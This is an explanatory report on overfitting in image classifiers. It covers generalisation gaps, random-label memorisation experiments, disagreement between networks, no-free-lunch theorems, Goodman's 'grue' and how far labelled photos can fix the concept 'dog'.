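# Overfitting in image classifiers, and why labelled photos alone cannot fix the concept "dog"

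## What is overfitting in a dog classifier?

Overfitting is a common failure of statistical models, including the neural networks used in modern image recognition. A model overfits when it does well on the examples used to set its parameters but clearly worse on new examples from the same source. The idea is older than machine learning. IEEE's *Overfitting* also describes it in regression, curve fitting and experimental design, wherever someone fits a flexible formula to a finite set of measurements and reproduces their chance variations along with the trend.

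A dog classifier is a program that labels a picture as "dog" or "not dog". It learns its rule from a finite set of photos that people have labelled. Many different rules label all of those photos correctly, but some of these rules fail on new photos from the same collection, and others fail only on photos from elsewhere. People call both failures "overfitting", although their causes and remedies differ.

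### From photo to label

A computer stores a photo as a grid of numbers. For example, *Image classification*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, provides code for a small network that tells dogs from cats. The code resizes every picture to 180 by 180 pixels and stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as values from 0 to 255, which makes 97,200 numbers per photo.

The network is a function that turns those numbers into a single number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the photo shows a dog. It works in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the outcome on. The textbook's small network has 1,569,089 adjustable numbers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes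 a trained cat classifier as a decision boundary, a surface through the space of all possible images with the cats on one side. Changing the weights moves this surface.

Training is the search for good weights. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, explains the procedure with images labelled "cat" and "non-cat", and nothing changes for dogs. It needs a loss, which is a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels. For a yes-or-no label the textbook uses cross-entropy. If *p* is the output for a photo, then

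loss = −ln *p* for a dog, and −ln(1 − *p*) for a non-dog.

A dog photo with an output of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss. The same photo with an output of 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss on the training photos, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

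*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the average loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many passes through the photos; one pass is an epoch. At no point does the procedure refer to dogs. It compares outputs with labels, and the labels are ones and zeros.

### Three targets

A dog classifier can do well on the training photos, on the source distribution, or as judged by the concept "dog". *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard formal picture, using the example of a newcomer to an island who must learn to predict which papayas taste good. The learner has a list *S* of *m* examples, drawn from a probability distribution *D* and labelled by a correct labelling function *f*. The learner has access only to *S*, not to *D* or *f*.

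For the textbook's network, the list is 2,000 training photos, 1,000 of dogs and 1,000 of cats. They come from a collection of 25,000 that Kaggle, a host of machine-learning competitions, released in 2013. The source distribution is the wider population of pictures that this collection samples, together with how often each sort of picture appears. The concept people mean by "dog" applies much more widely, including to images that no such collection would ever contain. Every non-dog in the Kaggle pictures is a cat, so the 2,000 labels give no information about whether foxes, goats or sofas are dogs, though people exclude those too.

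The gap between source and concept is easy to miss because the usual definition of error does not measure it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define the true error of a rule *h* as the probability that *h* disagrees with *f* on an example drawn at random from *D*. Disagreements count only in proportion to how often *D* produces them. If *D* contains no foxes, a rule that labels every fox a dog can have a true error of zero.

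### Measuring the gap

The training error is the share of the *m* training photos that the rule gets wrong. The true error, which also goes by the names risk and generalisation error, is the probability of a mistake on the source distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference:

gap = *P*(*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with *x* from *D*) − (wrong training photos) / *m*.

Nobody can compute the first term, because nobody has the whole of *D*. The standard substitute is a held-out test, which counts the classifier's mistakes on photos from the same source that were kept out of training. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns against treating the result as the true error, since it is a noisy estimate. With 2,000 test photos and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is only about 0.9 percentage points.

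However many training photos there are, a classifier's error on them is not a reliable estimate of its error on new photos. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) explains that the usual mathematical guarantees that a large sample's average will be close to the true value assume the classifier was fixed before the sample was drawn. These guarantees fail for the training photos because training chooses the classifier's weights to fit them.

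The same problem can arise with the test photos if a researcher tries twenty networks on them and reports the best. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh therefore reserve the test set for a final evaluation and recommend a third set, the validation set, for choosing between models. The textbook splits its 5,000 pictures into 2,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. In practice, reusing a test set may do less damage than the strict rule suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants had repeatedly checked their progress against the same held-out data, and found surprisingly little sign of harm.

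### The lookup table

The extreme case of overfitting is a lookup table that stores 2,000 training photos, half of them of dogs, with their labels. Given an image, the table returns the stored label if it finds an exact match and "non-dog" otherwise. Its training accuracy is 100%. On 2,000 new photos, again half of them of dogs, it finds no matches and labels every photo "non-dog". It is right about the 1,000 non-dogs and wrong about the 1,000 dogs, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

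The 50% figure depends on the share of test photos that show dogs. If only one in ten did, the same table would score 90% while still identifying none of the new dogs.

Exact matches practically never happen by chance, because there are 256 to the power 97,200 possible images at this size, a number with about 234,000 digits. The table labels even a stored dog photo "non-dog" if one pixel is brightened by one unit. This is pure memorisation, since the table gets a photo's label right only because that photo was in the training set.

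Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same construction in their papaya example, where the rule has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1/2. They conclude that a learner told only to minimise training error can legitimately return this rule, since no rule has a lower training error. They add that the rule is less artificial than it looks, because a polynomial can represent it. Neural networks are flexible enough to do something similar, and in experiments they have fitted even randomly assigned labels.

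A network trained on real labels usually performs better than the lookup table but worse than a perfect classifier. In the textbook's first run, training accuracy climbed to nearly 100%, while validation accuracy peaked at around 80%. The validation loss reached its lowest point after 10 epochs and then stalled, while the training loss kept falling. The version saved at that low point scored 78.6% on the test photos. The network overfits, with a gap of about 20 points between training and validation accuracy at the end of training, but it still classifies roughly four in five new photos correctly, which the lookup table could not do on a balanced test.

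artint.info's *Overfitting* notes that overfitted learners also become overconfident, giving probabilities more extreme than the data justify. An overfitted dog classifier may therefore assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong label, misleading anyone who relies on both about what the photo shows and how certain the classification is.

There is no agreed size of gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new photos at which a network counts as overfitted. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) argues that teachers and papers present overfitting as a yes-or-no condition when it is a matter of degree, and that some small gap is normal. A network with a large gap can still be the better choice. Suppose one network scores 100% in training and 90% on new photos, and another scores 75% and 74%. The first has ten times the gap but is the better dog classifier. *Dive into Deep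 Learning* (2021) says that the best deep networks often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only when it is an obstacle to reducing error on new examples.

### Capacity and the usual remedies

The classical explanation of overfitting is based on capacity, the range of patterns a model can represent. *Towards Few-Annotation Learning in Computer Vision* (2023) sets out the standard account. A model with too little capacity underfits, meaning it cannot label even the training photos well, and its error is high on both training and new photos. As capacity grows, the training error falls and the gap between it and the error on new photos widens. At first the training error falls faster than the gap widens, so the network improves on new photos. Past some optimal capacity, the gap widens faster than the training error falls, so the error on new photos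 rises again and its plot against capacity is U-shaped. The Edinburgh notes illustrate this by fitting curves to a handful of points, where a quadratic is too inflexible and a ninth-order polynomial shows clear signs of overfitting.

The right-hand side of the U rises because a flexible model can fit accidental details of its training photos. If one dog wears a red collar and another photo has a blurred corner, the model can learn a rule that uses those details to label those photos correctly. A different sample of 2,000 photos would have different accidental details and yield a different rule. Statisticians call this sensitivity "variance".

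The U-shaped curve is a good first guide, but it is incomplete because the test error of many modern networks falls a second time as they grow larger still. The curve also encourages a second notion of overfitting, that a simpler model would have generalised better. *What is overfitting* (2021), a philosophical abstract, separates this notion from the gap between training and test error, and notes that writers often confuse the two. A network can have a large gap even when no simpler network does better on new photos.

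The usual remedies all aim at the gap:

- More training photos leave less room for accidents, because a detail that happens to go with the label in 2,000 photos is less likely to do so in 200,000.
- Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, which holds the network to smoother rules.
- Early stopping ends training when the error on validation photos begins to rise, or keeps the weights from the best epoch, as the textbook's code does.
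- Augmentation makes altered copies of each training photo, for example by flipping, rotating or zooming, so that exact pixel values stop being a reliable guide to the label.

Another common technique is dropout, which Google's *Preventing Overfitting* describes as removing random units from the network during each training step. With augmentation and dropout together, the textbook's network began to overfit at around epoch 60 to 70 instead of epoch 10, and its test accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.9%. The textbook attributes the limited improvement to the fact that altered copies of 2,000 photos only remix the information already in those photos.

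### Two senses of the word

The textbook also says that with infinite data a network would never overfit, because it would be exposed to every aspect of "the data distribution at hand". That distribution depends on where the data come from, so even an infinite supply of Kaggle pictures would cover only the kinds of pictures in the Kaggle distribution.

In the narrow sense, a dog classifier overfits when it does well on its training photos but clearly worse on new photos from the same source distribution. People also use the word more broadly, for a classifier that relies on a rule that holds only in the place the photos came from. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports a similar complaint, that researchers overfit to benchmarks by building models that exploit artefacts in the data. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) gives the example of a dog that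 was trained only with its owner's voice and does not sit when a stranger says the same command.

The held-out test detects the first failure but can miss the second. Suppose that nearly all the dogs in a collection stand on grass and nearly all the non-dogs do not. A classifier that uses grass as a shortcut will do equally well on the training photos and on held-out photos from the same collection, so its generalisation gap will be close to zero. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes the structure that images share because of what their label means from the structure of their backgrounds, and expects training and test photos to have mostly the label-related structure in common. That expectation is reasonable for accidental details of single photos, but it fails for the grass, because the training and test photos share that too.

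From here on, this report uses "overfitting" only in the narrow sense. The distinction matters because the remedies above, including more photos of the same kind, reduce the gap within a source but don't guarantee accuracy on images from outside it.

To ground the concept "dog", the labelled photos would have to establish by themselves that the output "dog" stands for dogs and not for something else that accompanies the label in the collection, such as grass. This requires more than a small gap between training and test performance. The network's rule would also have to identify dogs correctly in images unlike any in the source, including images that show a dog without grass or grass without a dog.

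## Can a network fit every training photo and know nothing about dogs?

Someone could deliberately build a lookup table that fits all its photos and recognises no new dogs, but an ordinary network trained in the usual way can end up much the same. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training well-known networks on standard photo collections whose labels had been replaced with random ones.

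### Random labels

One of the collections was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos and 10,000 test photos of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include "dog" and "ship". With random labels, only about one in ten photos labelled "dog" shows a dog, the same share as among photos labelled "ship". Each photo keeps its random label throughout training, so the network has fixed labels to fit, but they cannot help it classify a new photo. The other collection was ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photos in 1,000 classes. The table gives results for versions of Inception, a convolutional network, meaning that its early layers pass small filters across the image to detect local patterns.

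| Collection | Labels | Dropout and weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | off | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | off | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | true | off | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | random | off | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | random | on | 91.18% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the network fitted both the real and the random labels perfectly with the same training settings, and training on the random labels took only a small multiple of the usual time. The generalisation gap was about 14 points with the real labels and about 90 with the random ones. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) interpret this to mean that training performance may imply "nothing at all" about performance on new examples.

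The result is awkward for the classical account of overfitting, because the network's capacity was the same both times. Learning theory even has a measure of capacity that closely resembles the experiment. Give each of *m* photos a random label σ of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a set of rules *H* is the best match that any rule in *H* can achieve with those labels, averaged over all the ways of drawing them:

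Rad(*H*) = average over σ of [ max over *h* in *H* of (1/*m*) Σ σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ].

A standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + Rad(*H*) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2*m* ).

If a network can fit any labels, Rad(*H*) is about 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the true error is at most about 100%, which is true of every rule.

A network needs surprisingly few weights to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* photos, each made up of *d* numbers. Their construction reduces each photo to a weighted sum of its pixels and sorts the photos by that sum, from lowest to highest. The hidden layer has one unit per photo, which outputs zero for any sum below a threshold set just under that photo's own. Only the first unit responds to the first photo, so its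 weight can be set to produce the first label. The first two units respond to the second photo, so the second weight can correct for the first unit's contribution, and so on for the remaining photos.

For the textbook's 2,000 photos of 97,200 numbers each, this comes to 101,200 weights. The textbook's network has more than fifteen times as many, but the theorem does not apply to it directly because it is convolutional. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, while in the experiments gradient descent found such weights.

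The usual remedies for overfitting did not prevent this. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels with dropout and weight decay switched on. The one exception on CIFAR-10 was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random labels under weight decay. On true labels, the networks generalised fairly well even without the remedies. Switching off augmentation and weight decay lowered the CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy by about three points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points to 59.80%, which is still about 600 times the rate of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, their term for these remedies, often helps but is neither necessary for good generalisation nor enough to ensure it.

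### Patterns before noise

A network trained on true labels doesn't necessarily store its photos one by one. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found several differences between training on real data and training on noise. In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits for one epoch from each of 100 sets of starting weights, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples consistently right and others consistently wrong. When they replaced the images with noise, all the examples were about equally hard. Storing examples one by one should work equally well for all of them, so the uneven difficulty of the real data suggests that the network was using patterns that some digits share and others lack.

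Arpit and colleagues also trained networks on collections in which only some of the labels were random. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels, which helps explain why early stopping works. They also found that dropout can slow the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real ones. This qualifies the earlier result, because a remedy that doesn't prevent memorisation may still delay it.

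The same order shows up in individual photos. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) randomised half of a collection's labels. Before the networks fitted the random labels, they assigned many of the affected training photos to their true class, even though training was pushing them towards the wrong one. A network would thus classify a cat photo labelled "dog" first as "cat" and only later as "dog". Most of the memorisation happened in the last layers, and resetting late layers to their weights from an earlier epoch restored accuracy on new photos.

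When labelling errors are confined to one class, a network can learn them along with the correct labels and make the same errors on new photos. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) mislabelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training photos as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. The network then classified roughly 30% of the dogs in the test photos as cats, and the mislabelling barely affected the other classes.

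### Disagreement between networks

A network trained on random labels scores no better than chance on new photos, but the labels might still determine a rule that it applies to those photos. For example, it might give each new photo the label of the most similar training photo. Other networks trained on the same random labels, and judging similarity in the same way, would then give the same outputs. Comparing several networks' outputs on new photos tests whether the labels determine such a rule.

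Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that when two networks are trained on true labels, each with a different sample of photos, the share of new photos on which they agree is roughly equal to their accuracy. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found much the same when both networks had the same training photos and differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the photos. Two networks that each get 15% of new photos wrong could disagree on none of them, if they made the same mistakes, or on 30%, if their mistakes never overlapped. The pattern in these experiments implies that they would disagree on about 12% to 15%.

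Jiang and colleagues prove that, averaged over training runs, disagreement equals error whenever the runs taken together are well calibrated. This means that among photos that 80% of the runs label "dog", about 80% show a dog. Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error matters most, and that checking calibration on a new collection requires labels. Disagreement is therefore an imperfect substitute for a labelled test, and is better suited to showing how far the training photos determine a network's outputs on other photos.

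### Twenty networks, one set of labels

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) used disagreement between networks to study memorisation. It trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in each of three conditions. The first used the photos with their true labels, the second gave the photos random labels, and the third replaced each photo with random pixels. Within a condition, the networks had the same inputs, labels and settings, and differed only in their starting weights, the random numbers from which gradient descent begins.

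For each image, a network outputs ten probabilities, one per class. Attri and Guth measure the uncertainty of such a list *p* by its entropy,

*H*(*p*) = −10 Σ *p* log₁₀ *p*,

which is 0 when the network is certain and 10 when it gives every class the same probability. Their measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is the entropy of the 20 networks' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies:

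disagreement = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/20) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ).

The subtraction separates disagreement from uncertainty. If all 20 networks are certain that an image shows a dog, both terms are 0, so the disagreement is 0. If every network gives all ten classes the same probability, both terms are 10, and the disagreement is also 0. If every network is certain but two networks choose each class, the first term is 10 and the second is 0, so the disagreement is at its maximum of 10. If ten networks are certain of "dog" and the other ten are certain of "cat", the disagreement is about 3.

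Networks trained with true labels disagreed little throughout training, on both the training photos and the test photos. Networks trained with random labels disagreed for a while on the training photos, then agreed almost perfectly. On the test photos, they grew more confident and disagreed more strongly as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Given a new photo of a dog, one such network might output "ship" with high probability and another "horse". The contrast between training and test images was even sharper with random pixels.

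Since the 20 networks had the same photos and labels, the differences between them must come from the starting weights. The labelled photos determined the outputs on the training set, but outputs on all other images depended largely on the starting weights. These differences also count against the idea that the networks copy the label of the most similar training photo, unless each network measures similarity differently.

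The starting weights did not decide quite everything. With random pixels, disagreement on test images closely followed the level expected if each network picked its class independently at random. With real photos and random labels, it stayed below that level, so the networks still had something in common, perhaps because real photos share edges and textures. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues, 2021) offers some support for this. In its experiments, sets of five networks tended to fit the same training images first, even when the labels were random. However, the earlier *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) found no such agreement under random labels, so the evidence is mixed.

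In a short preprint, Attri and Guth tested one small network design on one collection of tiny photos, with one random assignment of labels. They also mention further experiments in which they varied the starting weights and found that the predicted labels for a test image were spread evenly over the classes, but they don't show those results.

Older work supports the main finding. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared groups of five networks and found that those trained on random labels gave matching outputs on the training photos but not on the test photos. In their later layers, these networks were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on true labels. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, used larger networks of several designs. They generated images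 that strongly activated a given class in one network and passed them to the others. Networks trained on true labels responded very similarly, while those trained on random labels did not, even when they shared a design. But both studies used CIFAR-10 too, so nobody has yet shown in this way that the result holds for large photos or for today's largest networks.

### Why this does not make real classifiers lookup tables

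The random-label experiments establish that a perfect training score is compatible with having no usable rule for dogs. They don't establish that networks trained on true labels lack one. A definition of memorisation by Vitaly Feldman, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out in *Memorization in deep learning*, helps to separate the two cases. It compares training with and without a single photo:

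memorisation of a photo = *P*(its label comes out right, photo included) − *P*(its label comes out right, photo left out).

With ten classes and random labels, memorisation is about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for every photo. With true labels it varies from photo to photo, but we can estimate its average. A photo left out of training is in effect a new photo, so the average of the second term is close to the accuracy on new photos, and the average memorisation is close to the generalisation gap. That gap is about 0.14 for the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues, so most of its correct labels do not depend on having trained on the photo being labelled.

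Even networks that memorise random labels don't behave quite like lookup tables. If a network stored each photo separately, it would need the same number of passes through the collection to fit the photos, however many there were. Attri and Guth found that this number usually fell as the collection grew. The curve they fitted to their random-label results implies about 59 passes to reach 95% training accuracy with 3,125 photos, and about 36 with 50,000. Each point on the curve comes from a single training run, and they have no explanation for the effect.

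There is also no clear line between memorising and learning. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted about 70% of a set of random labels from the internal features of a network that had learned those features only from ImageNet's true labels. Wei and colleagues describe work in which networks learned useful features from random labels with the help of augmentation.

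Agreement among networks trained on true labels is good evidence that they have learned something the photos share, but weaker evidence that they have learned the concept "dog". Twenty networks that all relied on grass would agree just as well on test photos from the same source. Agreement can also stop predicting accuracy when the source changes. Jiang and colleagues tested networks across photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement remained a fair guide to error in most combinations of training and test style, but not when the networks were then trained on the photos and tested on cartoons or sketches.

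## Why do labelled photos leave the concept open?

Networks trained on the same random labels gave different outputs for new photos because the labels did not determine those outputs. True labels don't logically determine them either. Networks trained on true labels give the same outputs in practice because they also share a tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the same photos. Learning theorists call this tendency an inductive bias.

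### Ten photos left over

Suppose a collection holds 2,010 photos and people have labelled all but ten of them. Each of the ten either shows a dog or doesn't, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings of the whole collection agree with every label given so far. If a classifier has fitted the 2,000 training photos, one of these labellings matches it on all ten remaining photos and another matches it on none. Half of the labellings agree with the classifier on any given photo, so its average score across all 1,024 is 50%. This is true of the textbook's network, the lookup table, and a program that gives every new photo the label opposite to the network's.

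Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through the smaller case of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will taste good from its temperature, colour and smell. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of bowl. After someone has tasted six kinds, four labellings of the other two are still possible. Any pair of predictions for those two kinds is right on both under one labelling, right on one under two labellings, and wrong on both under the fourth.

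Most of the 1,024 labellings would seem absurd to a person. Some of them give different labels to two nearly identical photos of the same Labrador. But even these are consistent with the other 2,000 labels. The person rejects them because of prior ideas about which photos are alike and which similarities matter.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this kind of count into a general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns the target function *f*, which is the correct labelling of every possible image. The theorem measures error only on images outside the training set, and it gives all target functions equal weight. For two classes and any learning algorithm *A*,

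average over all *f* of [ error of *A* on images outside the training set ] = 1/2.

The proof pairs up the target functions. For every *f* that labels a given unseen image "dog", another function labels it "non-dog" and agrees with *f* on every other image. The training photos and their labels are the same under both functions, so the algorithm gives the unseen image the same label in both cases, which is correct for one function and wrong for the other.

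Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates the result by comparing two ways of choosing among algorithms. Cross-validation chooses the one with the lowest error on data held back from training, while "anti-cross-validation" chooses the one with the highest. Averaged over all target functions, the two do equally well. Wolpert admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, or even to construct targets on which it wins.

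Equal weighting is a very strong assumption. It makes the label of each unseen photo a fair coin toss, whatever the training labels were, which rules out learning from them from the start. This is Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main criticism of the theorem, and they say that Wolpert gives no good reason to weight target functions equally. Wolpert replies that equal weighting is only a tool for comparing algorithms, not a recommendation. He also argues that even if real targets are not equally likely, an uneven weighting could just as well favour a rival algorithm, so the user of an algorithm has to assume that the likely targets suit it.

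We can state exactly how special the assumption is for a related theorem about optimisation, the search for the input with the best value. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint report that when targets are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well if and only if the set of possible targets is closed under permutation. For photos, this would mean that moving the "dog" labels in a correct labelling to any other photos always produced another possible target. Igel and Toussaint add that practical problems are unlikely to have this property.

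A weaker version of the theorem needs no weighting of targets, and it matters more for dog classifiers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for every learner whose only input is labelled examples, there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. If a learner sees at most half of a population of equally common images, then averaged over all possible labellings, it gets half of the unseen images wrong, which is at least a quarter of the population. So on at least one labelling, its expected error is a quarter or more. A second learner that ignores its training photos and always outputs that labelling makes no mistakes on the same task.

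Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this idea to Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist who argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalise. "Bias" here means any reason for choosing between rules other than their fit to the training photos, not prejudice or error. A learner without bias keeps every labelling that agrees with its training photos and labels a new photo only if all those labellings agree about it. In the example above, any new photo is a dog in 512 of the 1,024 remaining labellings and a non-dog in the other 512, so the learner can repeat its training labels but can never label a new photo.

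### A dog version of "grue"

Most of the 1,024 labellings are haphazard and have no description shorter than a list of labels, but the same problem arises for rules that anyone can state in a sentence. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future time *t* and found to be green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same observations support the prediction that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this to show that even a guarantee that past patterns continue would help little, because the past contains many patterns and they continue in incompatible ways.

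Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, give an example with dogs. A child hears an adult call Max, a passing Dalmatian, a "dog". The word could apply to all dogs, all dogs except Labradors, or all dogs and the Lone Ranger's horse. It could also apply to undetached parts of dogs, a variant of a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. Quine, or to dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later.

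An image classifier receives pixels and no dates, but a similar rule works for pixels. It labels a picture "dog" if the picture shows a dog and no product launched after 2013, or a cat together with such a product. The Kaggle pictures date from 2013 or earlier, so none of them shows such a product, and the rule labels all 25,000 correctly. A held-out test on pictures from the same collection cannot distinguish this rule from the ordinary concept, but the rule mislabels a photo of a dog asleep beside a phone launched after 2013.

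Goodman argued that the ordinary rule is simpler only in some vocabularies. "Bleen" describes things examined before *t* and found to be blue, and all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", which sounds as contrived as the definition of "grue" sounds to an English speaker. Although this is no reason to expect blue emeralds, it means that a preference for the simpler rule relies on a prior choice of basic terms, which neither the emeralds nor the photos determine.

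### What a restriction buys

A learner that considers only a limited set of rules can have a real guarantee. Let *H* be a finite set of rules, one of which labels every photo in the source distribution correctly, and let the learner pick any rule in *H* that fits all *m* of its training photos. Call a rule bad if its true error is greater than ε. A bad rule labels one randomly drawn photo correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It labels *m* independently drawn photos correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the training photos is at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

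*m* ≥ ( ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

Suppose someone lists 20 features, such as a muzzle, fur and four legs, and considers only rules of the form "a dog is anything with all the features in this subset". There are 2²⁰ such rules, or about a million. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.01, or about 1,850 photos, so the textbook's 2,000 training photos would be enough. With 99% probability, every rule that fits them all is wrong on at most 1% of the source distribution. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 photos to the number needed.

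Without the restriction, the guarantee disappears. If *H* contains every labelling of a population of *N* images, then |*H*| = 2ᴺ, and the formula requires (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε photos. With ε = 0.01, that is more than 69 times the number of images in the population. A learner given that many random draws from equally common images would have seen practically all of them, so the bound guarantees nothing about images it has not seen. The requirement exceeds *N* for every ε below 0.69, and a coin toss already has an expected error of 0.5.

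The textbook's network lies between these two cases. It has 1,569,089 weights, which at 32 bits each allow about 2 to the power 50 million possible settings. By the formula, about 3.5 billion photos would be enough for a network of this size, though fewer may also be enough. The network reached roughly 80% accuracy on new photos after training on 2,000. Like the random-label experiments, this result indicates that capacity is a poor guide to how well a network will do, and that which rules it tends to learn matters more.

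A weaker guarantee holds if no rule in *H* is perfect. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a bound for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors. On average, the chosen rule's true error exceeds that of the best rule in *H* by at most √(ln|*H*| / 2*m*), which is about six percentage points for a million rules and 2,000 photos. But even the best rule may make many errors. Foxes, like dogs, have a muzzle, fur and four legs, and if no feature on the list separates the two, no number of photos will help the learner tell them apart.

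Both guarantees concern error on the source distribution, so they can't distinguish between concepts that agree there. Suppose *H* contains the ordinary rule for dogs and the rule that switches to cats when a recent product is in the picture. Both rules have zero error on the Kaggle pictures, and the bound is correct for both because it covers only pictures of that kind. More photos from the same source can eliminate only rules that make mistakes on such photos, so the only way to exclude the switching rule is to leave it out of *H* at the start.

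### One Dalmatian or three

People seem to learn words from far fewer than 1,850 examples, and usually without anyone pointing at things that are not dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with a model in which the learner has a degree of belief in each possible meaning. A prior *p*(*h*) says how plausible the meaning *h* is before any examples. The examples then change the beliefs according to Bayes' rule:

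*p*(*h* | examples) ∝ *p*(examples | *h*) × *p*(*h*).

Xu and Tenenbaum assume that the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to. If a meaning covers a certain number of objects, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1 divided by that number. For *n* examples that all fall under the meaning,

*p*(examples | *h*) = ( 1 / size of *h* )ⁿ,

and the probability is zero if any example falls outside it. They call this the size principle. It favours the smallest meaning that covers the examples, and the advantage grows exponentially with their number.

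In an example with made-up numbers, a word has three possible meanings, "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", with sizes 1, 10 and 100. The learner starts with a strong preference for naming things at the middle level, so the prior weights are 1, 20 and 1.

| Meaning | Size | Prior weight | Belief after one Dalmatian | Belief after three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 1 | 1 | 33% | 98% |
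| dog | 10 | 20 | 66% | 2% |
| animal | 100 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.0001% |

After one Dalmatian, the weights are 1 × 1, 20 × 1/10 and 1 × 1/100, or 1, 2 and 0.01, so "dog" is ahead. After three, they are 1, 0.02 and 0.000001, so "Dalmatian" is ahead. The second and third Dalmatians fit every meaning that the first did, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for three random examples all to be Dalmatians. If the examples had been a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, the weight of "Dalmatian" would have dropped to zero and "dog" would have had more than 99.9% of the total weight.

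Xu and Tenenbaum tested the model on 22 students. A puppet that spoke another language asked them to help pick out objects with names like "fep". The students saw either one or three photos of "feps" and chose the others from a display of 24 animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, they chose 96% of the objects that matched it most closely (other Dalmatians, for a Dalmatian), 76% of those at the middle level (other dogs) and 9% of those at the broad level (other animals). After three closely matching examples, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of the middle-level objects. When the three examples spanned the middle level, such as three different dogs, they chose 91%. These percentages are averages across the animals, vegetables and vehicles. Xu and Tenenbaum repeated the experiment with 36 children aged three to five, using toys instead of photos, and report that the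 children also adjusted their choices to the number and range of the examples.

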